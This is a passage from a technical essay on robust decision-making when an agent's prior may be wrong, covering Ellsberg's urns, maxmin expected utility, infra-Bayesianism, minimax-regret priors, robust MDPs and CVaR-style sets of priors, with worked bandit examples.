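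The second objection applies even if the truth is among the hypotheses. Suppose the true goal has a weight of 20% and a rival goal has 80%. Plan A scores 6 on both goals, while plan B scores 8 on the rival and 0 on the true goal. Plan B has the higher expected score, 6.4 against 6, so the agent chooses it and gives up the true goal. On Demski's first-pass analysis, a goal needs a weight of more than one half to be guaranteed any consideration.

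Armstrong answered that this holds only if the true goal is roughly linear in resources. If losing something essential is very bad, the agent will usually protect it. For example, if plan B scored −40 on the true goal, its average would be −1.6 and the agent would choose plan A. Demski agreed that some further assumption was needed, but considered a different one. Hypotheses that keep a substantial weight have all fitted the same data, so they should mostly agree, and it should be hard to score well on most of them while scoring very badly on one. Demski doubted that this was quite enough.

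Another commenter expected the agent to ask its overseers before choosing a plan like B. Demski replied that asking more questions eventually stops being worthwhile, and the agent then optimises under whatever uncertainty remains. Demski also mentioned another way to combine the goals, which is to raise each score to the power of its weight and multiply the results. Plan A then scores 6 and plan B scores 0, though Demski expected this rule to have problems of its own.

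If 20% is the right weight, choosing plan B is not a mistake. The objection matters when the true goal has less weight than it should, which means the prior is again misspecified. It matters more for a powerful agent, which searches more plans and so is more likely to find one like B.

### Ellsberg's urns and sets of priors

In a single game, an agent that is certain of 30% and an agent that gives equal weight to 10% and 50% make the same choice. Many people feel that the two agents should be free to choose differently. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes situations in which reasonable people knowingly depart from Savage's axioms.

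One example involves two urns with 100 balls each. Urn A has 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and the mix in urn B is unknown. A correct bet on the colour of a ball pays $100. People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from urn A. No probabilities fit these choices. Preferring urn A for black implies that black has a probability below one half in urn B, and preferring it for red implies the same for red, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. A larger prior doesn't explain the choices either. If it treats the colours alike, each has a probability of exactly one half in urn B, and the urns should be equally attractive. Savage himself violated the axioms when he first faced choices of this kind.

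Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain the pattern by giving the person a set C of priors. The value of an act f is its expected utility under the least favourable of them:

> V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[ u(f) ].

If C allows every mix in urn B, a bet on either colour there is worth 0, compared with 50 for urn A. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms. Most are standard, but two replace Savage's stricter requirement. The first says that mixing each of two acts with the same sure outcome never reverses the preference between them. The second says that a person who is indifferent between two acts likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. For instance, flipping a coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B gives an even chance of winning whatever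 the mix, so it is worth 50.

Sets of priors give objectives that range from Bayesian to robust. If C contains one prior, the rule maximizes ordinary expected utility, and if C contains every distribution over the possible worlds, it maximizes expected utility in the worst world. In the reversible two-machine example, an agent that puts p between 0.2 and 0.5 expects at least 6.32 from trying the unknown machine, so it tries it. If the range starts at 0.1, that lower bound falls to 5.86 and the agent stays with the safe machine.

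### Plans that the agent abandons

The case against sets of priors begins with what happens when the agent learns something. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) use the example of an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions.

| Winning colours | Chance of winning | Worst-case value of a prize of 10 |
|---|---|---|
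| Black | 1/3 | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | 6.67 |

Suppose yellow wins in any case, and the agent must add either red or black. It plans to add red, for a guaranteed 6.67. Before it commits, it learns that the ball is not yellow and updates every prior in its set by Bayes' rule. The chance of red given "not yellow" ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of black from 1/3 to 1. In the worst case, red is worth 0 and black is worth 3.33, so the agent switches to black. Its actual bet is therefore "black or yellow", which it had originally valued at half as much as its plan to add red.

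The plan stopped working because yellow was a hedge against there being few red balls. Fewer red balls means more yellow ones, so the unknown proportion doesn't matter while both colours win. Once yellow is ruled out, the agent is fully exposed to the uncertainty about red.

An agent that doesn't foresee the switch can lose money for certain. It would turn down a free bet on "black or yellow" and pay a small fee to choose its colour after the announcement, intending to choose red. It would then choose black and end up with the free bet minus the fee. An agent that does foresee the switch would pay up to 3.33 not to hear whether the ball is yellow, because its bet is worth 6.67 without the announcement and only 3.33 with it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a rational person should find this embarrassing. They suggest that people choose as they do in Ellsberg's experiments because, in ordinary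 life, whoever offers a bet may have rigged the odds, and people mistakenly apply the same sensible caution to an urn that nobody can manipulate.

Siniscalchi's defence is that an agent can have any two of unrestricted attitudes to unknown probabilities, consequentialism and dynamic consistency, but not all three. An agent that can bind itself to a plan is never worse off with more information, because it can ignore it. The agent with the urn pays to stay ignorant because it has no other way to commit to red.

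Hanany and Klibanoff instead keep the plan and change how the agent updates, dropping the priors that would make it switch. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the agent's beliefs then depend on more than the evidence. Suppose the agent can pay 3 in advance to make yellow a winning colour. If it pays, it should choose red after "not yellow", and if it doesn't, it should choose black, although the announcement and the remaining prizes are the same. Siniscalchi shares some of this unease but points out that allowing such dependence is the whole purpose of giving up consequentialism.

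Hill (2020) argues in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* that the supposed conflict comes from analysing the wrong decision tree. An agent can break a plan only for contingencies it had in mind. If it expected to hear "yellow" or "not yellow", consistency would require a set of priors with the rectangular structure described earlier, and such a set does not produce Ellsberg's choices. Hill also finds that an agent refuses information only when accepting it would compromise other information it had expected to receive.

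This is a good defence of people, whose expectations are often vague, but it helps less with an artificial agent whose designer has specified what it will observe. For the urn, a rectangular set lets the chance of yellow and the chance of black given "not yellow" vary independently. The lowest probability of black is then 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The agent's plans are consistent because it has discarded its knowledge that a third of the balls are black.

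The conflict arises when an agent replans with an updated set, so an agent can avoid it by computing a whole history-dependent policy at the start and following it.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as an attempt to make such replanning consistent while relaxing realizability. Its hypotheses can be partial. For example, one might state that every second bit in a sequence is 0 and leave the other bits open. Formally, a hypothesis is the set of all environments that fit its description. The true environment has to belong to such a set, but the agent needs no exact model of it. The agent plans for the worst case in everything the hypothesis leaves open. In AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy credits the theory with three additions to earlier work on sets of priors: a contribution to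 the update rule, a connection to regret bounds and MDPs, and an application to problems in which someone predicts the agent's behaviour. The post series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers the known regret bounds for MDPs with this kind of uncertainty.

The basic object is a probability distribution μ over histories (not a single MDP here) with a scale λ and an offset b. It gives a return function f the value

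> λ E_μ[f] + b,

and the agent's belief is a set of these objects, with the lowest value counting. After an observation, the agent keeps the part of μ that fits the observation. It adds to b the return it would have expected on the branches that the observation ruled out. A final rescaling doesn't affect which choice is best.

The urn shows what the offset does. Let r be the probability of red, between 0 and 2/3. "Not yellow" rules out a branch with probability 2/3 − r on which the agent would have won 10, so the offset is 10(2/3 − r). Choosing red is now worth

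> 10r + 10(2/3 − r) = 6.67

for every r. Choosing black is worth 10/3 + 10(2/3 − r), which falls to 3.33 when r is 2/3. The agent sticks to red, as planned. If yellow had not been a winning colour, the offset would have been zero and the agent would have chosen black. In Siniscalchi's terms, then, infra-Bayesianism gives up consequentialism, and the complaint about sunk costs applies to it as well.

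### The 2026 implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The designer can combine hypotheses with weights, as a Bayesian would, or without weights, in which case the agent evaluates each policy by the worst hypothesis. The agent stores only the extreme points of its set, because the other points aren't needed to find the minimum.

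The first test was a check. With a single distribution in its set, the agent matched a Bayesian agent exactly on four two-armed bandits.

In the second test, the payout probabilities could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. It would do so even if the first arm kept paying more, since an adversary might lower that arm's payout probability once the agent switched. Its regret is at most 0.3 per round, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always pulls the first arm. But each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

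The third test was Newcomb's problem, which breaks the earlier condition that the environment must not depend on the agent's policy. A transparent box holds $1. An opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking only the opaque box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. The agent chose the better policy at every accuracy, switching from two boxes to one at 55%. It was given the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs, so the test covered its decision rule but not learning.

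The last test comes closest to the trap version of the two-machine example. One arm pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, pulling the better-paying arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm was better, but not to whether the world was risky. The table compares this agent with Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest estimated value.

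| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Posterior sampling did almost as badly when the prior was wrong, with a median regret of 595.2. In the table, the infra-Bayesian agent never had lower regret than the Bayesian agent when the prior was correct, and its median regret was about a hundred times as high where most worlds were safe.

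The infra-Bayesian agent's large advantage in the risky worlds was over an agent that was 99% confident the world was safe. The regret figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average, while each pull of the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4. An agent that maximises its expected next reward should therefore avoid the arm that is better in safe worlds as soon as it gives the risky world a probability above 4%. A Bayesian agent that gave equal weight to 1% and 99% as the probability of a risky world would start at 50%. It would begin as cautiously as the infra-Bayesian agent and have about the same regret in safe worlds.

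## Is a robust policy a Bayes-optimal policy for the worst prior?

A Bayesian agent with a sufficiently pessimistic prior would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent in the last experiment. More generally, if there are finitely many possible MDPs and the number of rounds is fixed, a robust policy is Bayes-optimal for the least favourable prior, which is the prior that makes the best achievable expected payoff as low as possible. But that prior is derived from the payoffs rather than from evidence, so the result gives no reason to think that prior is correct.

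### The game against nature

Suppose nature picks a prior β over a finite set of MDPs while the agent picks a policy π, and neither sees the other's choice. The agent wants U(π, β) to be high and nature wants it to be low. The agent may use the whole history and may randomise. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so

> max over π of min over β of U(π, β) ≤ min over β of max over π of U(π, β).

The left side is the return a robust agent can guarantee. It would be the same if nature had to pick a single MDP, because an average return over MDPs is never lower than the lowest return among them. The right side is the average return of a Bayes-optimal agent under the least favourable prior.

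The two sides are equal by the minimax theorem. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this equality for finitely many MDPs with finitely many states and actions, a known reward function and a finite horizon. There are then only finitely many deterministic policies, and a randomised policy is a probability distribution over them. The average return is therefore linear in the agent's probabilities and in nature's, as the standard theorem for two-player games requires.

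Let π∗ be a robust policy, β∗ a least favourable prior and v the common value of the two sides. Then

> v ≤ U(π∗, β∗) ≤ U∗(β∗) = v.

The first inequality holds because π∗ guarantees at least v against every prior, and the second because no policy beats the Bayes-optimal one. So π∗ has the highest average return under β∗. The same argument works for regret, with the inequalities reversed.

### The worst prior for two machines

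In the reversible two-machine example, the Bayes-optimal policy earns the larger of 6 and 5.4 + 4.6p, where p is the prior probability of the good world. Its return is lowest, at 6, for every p up to 0.130, so all of these priors are least favourable for return. The policy with the best worst-case return stays safe, as does a Bayesian agent with p below 0.130.

Minimizing worst-case regret leads to a different policy. If the agent tries the unknown machine with probability q and otherwise stays safe, its expected regret is 4(1 − q) in the good world and 0.6q in the bad one. The worst-case regret is smallest when these are equal, at q = 4/4.6 = 0.870, where both are 0.522. The worst prior makes the agent indifferent between trying the machine and staying safe, so 4p = 0.6(1 − p) and p = 0.130.

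| Policy | Regret in the good world | Regret in the bad world | Average regret at p = 0.130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay safe | 4 | 0 | 0.522 |
| Try once, keep the better machine | 0 | 0.6 | 0.522 |
| Try with probability 0.870 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |

All three policies are best responses to the worst prior, but only the mixture minimises the worst-case regret. A designer who computed the worst prior and gave it to a standard planner might get the policy that stays safe, which can lose 4. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that, with finitely many policies, the worst prior lies at a point where at least two best responses tie, and the minimax policy has to mix them.

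The correct mixture has the same regret in every MDP to which the worst prior gives positive weight. Its average regret under that prior equals its maximum regret, which is possible only if its regret reaches the maximum in each of those MDPs. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014) call such policies "equalising" in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*. The guarantee is an average over the agent's coin flip. If nature could see the flip before choosing the world, the agent could guarantee only 0.6, by always trying.

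Randomising isn't always necessary. In the trap version, an agent that plays the known machine for j rounds before trying the unknown one has regret 0.4j in the good world and 6 − 0.6j in the bad one. With j = 6, both are 2.4, which is the minimax regret. The least favourable prior is p = 0.6, where the agent is indifferent between trying the unknown machine at any time and never trying it.

### Return or regret as the target

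Worst-case return can't be used to choose between policies if one possible world never pays anything, but worst-case regret can. Every policy has zero regret in such a world, so adding one to the reversible version doesn't change the minimax-regret policy, which still tries with probability 0.870. Worst-case return also doesn't account for the size of a missed gain. An agent that maximises it would stay safe even if a good machine paid 1,000 a round.

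Hedging against regret lowers the average return only slightly in the reversible version. At p = 0.3 the mixture earns 6.68 on average, compared with 6.78 for the Bayes-optimal policy and 6 for staying safe. But in the trap version, the policy that waits six rounds is certain to spring the trap if the world is bad. At p = 0.3 it earns 4.8 on average, while the Bayes-optimal policy and the policy with the best worst-case return both earn 6. Regret counts a missed gain the same as a loss of equal size. If losing the entire return is worse than missing a gain of that size, the designer has to include the difference in the rewards.

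### The tangent-line picture

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a graph for two MDPs to illustrate how much return is lost when the prior is wrong. The horizontal axis is the probability of one of the MDPs, and the vertical axis is average return. Each fixed policy appears as a straight line, because its average return is a weighted average of its returns in the two MDPs. The Bayes-optimal return at each probability is the height of the highest line there, so it traces a convex curve.

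The expected value of a policy planned for a belief p₀ is a line that touches the curve at p₀. If the true probability is p, the agent's loss is the vertical gap between the line and the curve at p. In the reversible version, an agent that believes p = 0.3 when the truth is 0.05 earns 5.63 instead of 6. If the truth is 0.9, it loses nothing, because trying is still the best policy there. Where the curve is smooth, the loss from a small error grows with the square of the error, but at a kink, where the best policy changes, it grows in direct proportion.

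The graph also shows regret. Another straight line, from 6 at p = 0 to 10 at p = 1, gives the average return of an agent that knows the world in advance. A policy's Bayesian regret is its vertical distance below this line. The Bayes-optimal curve is furthest below the line at p = 0.130, which is the least favourable prior for regret. The minimax policy's return is a parallel line 0.522 lower, so its regret is the same under every prior. Any other policy has its greatest regret at one end of the graph, where a single MDP is certain.

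### Which games have a value?

A game has a value if neither player gains from moving second. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the finite setting, the games over return and over Bayesian regret both have values. The value of the regret game equals the highest Bayesian regret that a Bayes-optimal agent can have under any prior.

The result fails if nature instead maximises the agent's shortfall from a Bayes-optimal agent that knows the prior. An agent that sees the prior first can plan for it and have no shortfall. If the agent commits first, nature can choose an MDP in which the agent's policy isn't optimal. In the reversible version, the worst shortfall is 0 if the agent sees the prior first and 0.522 if it commits first. The game has no value whenever two of the MDPs have no optimal policy in common.

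Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that the regret game generally has no value either if the agent can't randomise. The reversible version is an example, since the best deterministic policy has a worst-case regret of 0.6 instead of 0.522. The trap version is an exception, because waiting six rounds has the same effect as randomising. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether the game has a value when nature chooses from an infinite family of priors, such as those that describe unknown transition probabilities by counts.

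*Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to continuous states and actions. The extension requires the set of environments to be compact, which roughly means closed and bounded. Each policy's regret must also be bounded and vary continuously with the environment.

Their theorem turns a bound on Bayesian regret that holds for every prior into a bound on worst-case regret. For K machines that pay 0 or 1, Bubeck and Liu's bound of 14√(TK) holds for every prior, so some policy must have a regret of at most 14√(TK) in every environment. The argument proves that this policy exists but doesn't show how to construct it.

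### Wald's complete class theorem

Wald's complete class theorem connects a much larger group of policies, the admissible ones, to priors. A policy is admissible if no other policy does at least as well in every MDP and better in at least one. With finitely many MDPs and a finite horizon, every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. If the set of MDPs is infinite, the theorem needs further conditions, and some admissible policies may be only limits of Bayes-optimal ones.

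The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its returns in the different MDPs. Since the agent can randomise, these points form a convex set, and an admissible policy lies on its upper boundary. A flat surface can touch the set at that point without cutting through it, and the slope of the surface gives the weights of the prior. In the reversible version, the admissible policies lie on the segment from (6, 6) for staying safe to (10, 5.4) for trying. The slope of this segment corresponds to p = 0.130, so every mixture of the two policies is Bayes-optimal for that prior.

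The converse needs a prior with positive weight on every MDP. An agent that is certain of the good world might play the unknown machine in every round, whatever it pays. This policy is Bayes-optimal for p = 1, but it earns 0 in the bad world, so it is dominated by the policy of trying the unknown machine once and then keeping the better machine.

### Why the worst prior doesn't deserve belief

By the complete class theorem, an admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, however the agent came to choose it. An agent that tries the unknown machine because it likes the colour is Bayes-optimal for p = 0.5, but liking the colour isn't evidence that half the machines are good. Similarly, the prior that the minimax theorem gives for the robust policy isn't based on any information about how often each MDP occurs.

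The worst prior also changes when only the agent's plans change. For n rounds of the reversible version, the least favourable prior for regret is

> p = 0.6 / (0.4n + 0.6).

This is 13% for ten rounds, 1.5% for a hundred and 0.15% for a thousand, but the share of good machines in a hall can't depend on how many rounds a visitor plans to play.

Kleine Buening and colleagues found the same dependence in bandits whose machines pay 0 or 1 at random. With two machines and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst prior they found was roughly Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each machine's payout rate. This is close to the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), but gives slightly more weight to very high and very low rates. With more machines or a higher discount factor, the worst prior gave less weight to these extremes. Regret was highest when the machines had identical priors, which gave the agent no initial reason to prefer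 one over another.

At least in the finite setting, a robust policy is therefore optimal for some prior, so it is not an alternative to having one. The designer never had to state that prior, and it may be wrong.

### Computing the worst prior

The 2014 paper by Androulakis and Dimitrakakis adapts a method from the theory of learning from expert advice. The agent gives every candidate policy a weight and picks policies in proportion to these weights. In each round, nature responds with the prior that is worst for the current mixture, and the agent then raises the weights of the policies that do well under that prior. If returns lie between −1 and 1 and the agent can evaluate every policy exactly, its average shortfall per round after K rounds with N policies is at most

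> 2√(log N / K).

The number of policies enters only through its logarithm, but the agent still has to evaluate all of them. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis concluded that there didn't appear to be a useful procedure for larger problems.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose two algorithms. One is a cutting-plane method that narrows down the worst prior when an exact planner is available:

1. Start with the set of all priors and choose one near the centre.
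2. Compute the Bayes-optimal policy for that prior and its regret in each MDP.
3. Discard every prior under which this policy has a lower average regret than under the chosen one.
4. Repeat with the priors that remain.

The discarded priors can't be the worst, because a Bayes-optimal agent would have less regret under them than under the prior just tested. In the reversible version, the method might start at p = 0.5. Trying is the best policy there and has regret only in the bad world, so the method discards every p above 0.5. At 0.25 it again discards the higher values. At 0.125 staying safe is best and has regret only in the good world, so the method discards the lower values. The worst prior must now lie between 0.125 and 0.25.

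With more MDPs, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume with high probability. If the planner is slightly suboptimal, the method still finds a prior nearly as bad as the worst one.

The other algorithm, gradient descent-ascent, adjusts the policy and the prior in turn. It samples MDPs from the current prior, changes the policy slightly to reduce its average regret, then shifts the prior towards the MDPs in which regret is high. At the end, it returns a policy and prior picked at random from all those it has produced.

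When there are finitely many MDPs and the policy has separate parameters for each history, the algorithm provably approaches a point where small changes to the policy no longer help much. The bound on the number of steps grows at least as fast as the tenth power of the horizon. There is no such guarantee for general neural-network policies or for infinite families of priors.

### Experiments against a uniform prior

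Kleine Buening and colleagues compared minimax policies with policies that are Bayes-optimal for a uniform prior. In the experiments with finite sets of MDPs, they generated MDPs with random transition probabilities, a horizon of five steps, and a reward for taking one particular action in the last state. With two MDPs, the minimax policy's regret was the same under every prior, as the theory predicts. On five sets of 16 MDPs with a discount factor of 0.9, the minimax policy had a significantly lower worst-case regret than the policy for the uniform prior. The large gap is the useful finding, because an exact minimax policy's worst-case regret can't be higher than another policy's.

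The larger experiment is a harder test because the algorithm could find only an approximate solution. The MDPs had five states, two actions and unknown transition probabilities, and each run lasted 1,000 steps. Kleine Buening and colleagues compared the minimax policy with the best responses they had found to the uniform prior and to the worst prior. They tested all three under six distributions:

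- the uniform prior;
- the worst prior the algorithm had found;
- two priors in between;
- a nearly uniform prior over deterministic MDPs;
- the Chain environment, a single standard test problem.

Taking all six together, the minimax policy was the most robust.

*Priors and uncertainty in reinforcement learning* (Jorge, 2023), a thesis by one of the same researchers, compares the minimax and uniform-prior policies as the test distribution moves from the worst prior towards the uniform one. The minimax policy has lower regret everywhere except very close to the uniform prior, as the tangent-line picture would suggest. The comparison doesn't show how often real environments come from distributions near the worst prior, which determines whether the minimax policy's protection is worth its higher regret near the uniform prior.

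### Rectangular uncertainty sets

Most robust MDP methods don't solve this game over a fixed list of MDPs. They use a rectangular uncertainty set, in which nature's choices for different states and actions are independent, so a planner can find the worst case one state at a time:

> V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) },

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of distributions that nature may choose for that state and action. As noted earlier, such a set can include combinations that cannot occur, and guarding against them can be costly.

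Suppose a hall has the known machine, which pays 0.6, and two unknown machines, A and B. Exactly one of the unknown machines pays 1 every round, and the other pays nothing. An agent that tries one of them and switches if it pays nothing earns 10 or 9 over ten rounds. If it flips a coin to decide which to try first, it earns 9.5 on average, whichever one pays. Under any prior over the two possible worlds, the Bayes-optimal policy also averages at least 9.5.

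If we treat each machine as a state with its own uncertainty, the rectangular set includes a world in which both A and B are bad, because either might be. The robust policy stays with the known machine and earns 6. A robust MDP can therefore be more pessimistic than any prior over the MDPs the designer considers possible. The minimax theorem still applies to the enlarged set, but the least favourable prior now gives weight to a world that can't occur.

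Rectangularity also removes the incentive to learn. For each state and action, let P∗ be the distribution that attains the minimum in the equation above. With P∗ in place of the minimum, the equation becomes the ordinary one for a single known MDP, and the robust policy is optimal for that MDP. The least favourable prior can then put all its weight on that MDP, which leaves the agent nothing to learn. In the enlarged hall, that MDP is the world in which both unknown machines are bad.

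Grand-Clément's example of a robust policy with memory works the same way. Memory stops helping once the worst prior can put all its weight on the model in which both actions are equally good.

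## How can a policy be protected against a prior that is somewhat wrong?

The least favourable prior depends only on the payoffs, so a designer who plans for it throws away whatever is known about how often each MDP occurs. A less drastic option is to keep the estimated prior β and let the adversary alter it within limits. The designer picks a set Γ of priors near β, and the agent solves

> choose π to maximise the minimum of U(π, β′) over all β′ in Γ.

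Statisticians call this rule Γ-minimax. Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good proposed versions of it in the early 1950s for problems in which the prior is only partly known. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) explains that when the game against the adversary has a value, the solution is Bayes-optimal for the least favourable prior in Γ. The rule has the same form as Gilboa and Schmeidler's, so it also goes from Bayesian to fully robust as Γ grows, and it is subject to the same dispute over whether ambiguity aversion is rational.

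### Three sets and their objectives

Contamination supposes that the prior is right with probability 1 − ε and that otherwise anything could be true. Γ then contains every mixture (1 − ε)β + εν, where ν is any distribution over the possible MDPs. The adversary controls only ν and puts all of it on the MDP in which the policy does worst. The objective is therefore

> (1 − ε) U(π, β) + ε × the minimum of U(π, μ) over all μ.

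Another option is to limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered prior and the original,

> D(β′‖β) = Σ β′(μ) log( β′(μ)/β(μ) ),

which is zero if the two are equal and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Γ is a ball that contains every prior with a divergence of at most κ. It is easier to see what the adversary does if it pays a price θ per unit of divergence instead of facing a fixed limit. Its best choice is then to multiply each β(μ) by exp(−U(π, μ)/θ) and rescale, which shifts probability smoothly towards the MDPs in which the policy earns little. Call this tilted prior β°. For any other β′,

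> U(π, β′) + θD(β′‖β) = −θ log Σ β(μ) exp(−U(π, μ)/θ) + θD(β′‖β°).

The last term is never negative and is zero at β°, so the agent maximises −θ log Σ β(μ) exp(−U(π, μ)/θ). This objective is exponential and risk-averse, and for large θ it is roughly the mean return minus 1/(2θ) times its variance across MDPs. In their book *Robustness*, the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted this approach from control theory to describe decision-makers who doubt their own models.

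The designer can also cap how far the adversary may scale up any probability. For some α between 0 and 1, Γ contains every prior with β′(μ) ≤ β(μ)/α for all μ. To do the most harm, the adversary raises the MDP in which π earns least to its limit, then the next worst, and continues until the probabilities sum to 1. With any other choice, it could still lower the average by moving probability from a better MDP to a worse one. Since each probability grows by a factor of 1/α, the total reaches 1 when the raised MDPs had a combined probability of α under β. (The adversary may raise the last of them only part of the way.) All the better MDPs get zero. The minimum is therefore

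> (1/α) × the sum of β(μ)U(π, μ) over the worst α share of the MDPs,

which is simply the average return in that share. Its usual name is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, and banking regulations rely on it. At α = 1 it equals the expected return, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case.

In the trap version of the two-machine example, with p = 0.7 and α = 0.5, the adversary can double the bad world's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for the good world. Trying the unknown machine is then worth 4, while staying safe is worth 6.

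### How much error the two-machine decisions survive

With two worlds, each of these sets is an interval of values for p. Trying earns more in the good world than in the bad one, so the worst prior has the lowest p. The agent tries if that lowest p is above the usual threshold, which is 0.130 in the reversible version and 0.6 in the trap version.

| Set of priors | Lowest p in the set | Reversible, p = 0.3: agent tries if | Trap, p = 0.7: agent tries if |
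|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | (1 − ε)p | ε < 0.565 | ε < 0.143 |
| Kullback–Leibler ball | where the divergence reaches κ | κ < 0.080 | κ < 0.023 |
| Cap of 1/α | 1 − (1 − p)/α | α > 0.805 | α > 0.75 |

In the reversible version, trying is still the better choice even if the prior is more likely than not to be worthless, but in the trap version, a one in seven chance that the prior is worthless is enough to make not trying better.

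Which decision is more fragile depends on the set. Under contamination, the reversible decision withstands about four times as much error as the trap decision, but under the cap it changes first. In the reversible version, at p = 0.3, the bad world already has 70% of the probability, and raising that by a quarter is enough to change the decision. The trap version starts with the bad world at 30%, which has to grow by a third. A designer therefore has to consider what kind of error is likely as well as how large it might be.

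Using a penalty θ instead of a fixed ball also changes the agent's behaviour. In the trap version at p = 0.7, the agent doesn't switch abruptly from trying the unknown machine to avoiding it. At θ = 11.3, for example, it plays the known machine for five rounds and then tries the unknown one, as the agent with the square-root utility did.

The ball and the cap can only reweight MDPs to which β gives positive probability. In the trap version, if the agent is certain that the world is good, no value of κ or α will make it stay safe, but contamination will once ε exceeds 0.4. Contamination has the usual weakness of worst-case return, in that it changes nothing if the designer's list includes a world where no policy earns anything.

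### Risk aversion and doubt about the prior

Suppose two designers have the same prior. One trusts it completely but dislikes the risk that comes from not knowing which MDP is true, and so maximises the average return in the worst α share of MDPs. The other is indifferent to risk but suspects that the prior may understate the probability of any MDP by a factor of up to 1/α. By the derivation above, they solve the same problem and choose the same policy.

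The equivalence is not special to CVaR. Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*, use a theorem from mathematical finance about "coherent" risk measures. A measure is coherent if it meets four conditions:

- Doubling every return doubles the value.
- Adding a sure amount to every return adds that amount to the value.
- Raising some returns and lowering none never lowers the value.
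- The value of two returns together is at least the sum of their separate values.

By the theorem, a measure is coherent exactly when it equals the minimum expected return over some closed, convex set of reweighted priors. The exponential objective with a fixed θ isn't coherent, because measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars would change the agent's choices. With a Kullback–Leibler ball of fixed κ, the choices don't depend on the unit.

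The equivalence depends on which uncertainty the risk measure covers. Suppose an agent plays once and can choose between two machines. One is known to pay 1 or 0 with equal odds. The other is untested and either always pays 1 or always pays 0, also with equal odds. Sharma and colleagues first average over chance within each model, then apply the risk measure only to the uncertainty about the model. At α = 0.5, this makes the known machine worth 0.5 and the untested one 0. If the agent instead applies CVaR to the final payout, it no longer distinguishes uncertainty about the model from chance, and both machines are worth 0 because the worst half of the outcomes pays nothing.

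Han, He and Liu (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use one risk measure for variation in outcomes under a given model and another for uncertainty about the model. In their example, a policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but is unsure of the income distribution. The inner measure averages the incomes of the poorest 5% under each plausible distribution, and the outer measure averages these figures over the worst half of the distributions. With a single 5% measure over incomes pooled from all the distributions, the policymaker might largely overlook the poor in all but the bleakest ones.

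### Planning when the adversary can change the prior

The robust adaptive Monte Carlo planning algorithm (RAMCP) of Sharma and colleagues handles a finite list of models. It treats the problem as a game and repeats three steps:

1. Simulate futures in every model, weighting the results by the adversary's current prior, and use them to improve the policy.
2. Estimate the policy's average return in each model.
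3. Find the allowed prior under which that return is lowest, which is a small linear programme.

The agent then plays a mixture of the policies it found. Mixing matters because the adversary's best reply can jump between extremes, as it did in a small bandit test at α = 0.25, while the running average stabilizes. Sharma and colleagues prove that one version converges to an optimal policy. A faster version has no such proof but gave nearly the same results. Both simulate every possible sequence of actions, so they are practical only for short horizons.

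In the main test, an agent chose among three treatments for a patient with 15 possible response profiles. The prior gave the first profile a weight of 25% and split the rest evenly. The ordinary Bayesian planner had the highest average return when patients came from this prior, but its return dropped quickly as the true distribution shifted. With α = 0.2, the average return was lower under the prior but much less sensitive to the shift. Sharma and colleagues recommend α = 0.6 as a compromise, since it improved robustness with only a small loss in average return. But the shifts in the test were adversarial, and a prior that was too pessimistic would have favoured the Bayesian planner.

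Sharma and colleagues justify the method partly by arguing that only one model is true, so any belief spread over several must be wrong. This argument is too broad, because by the same reasoning even a correct prior would be wrong.

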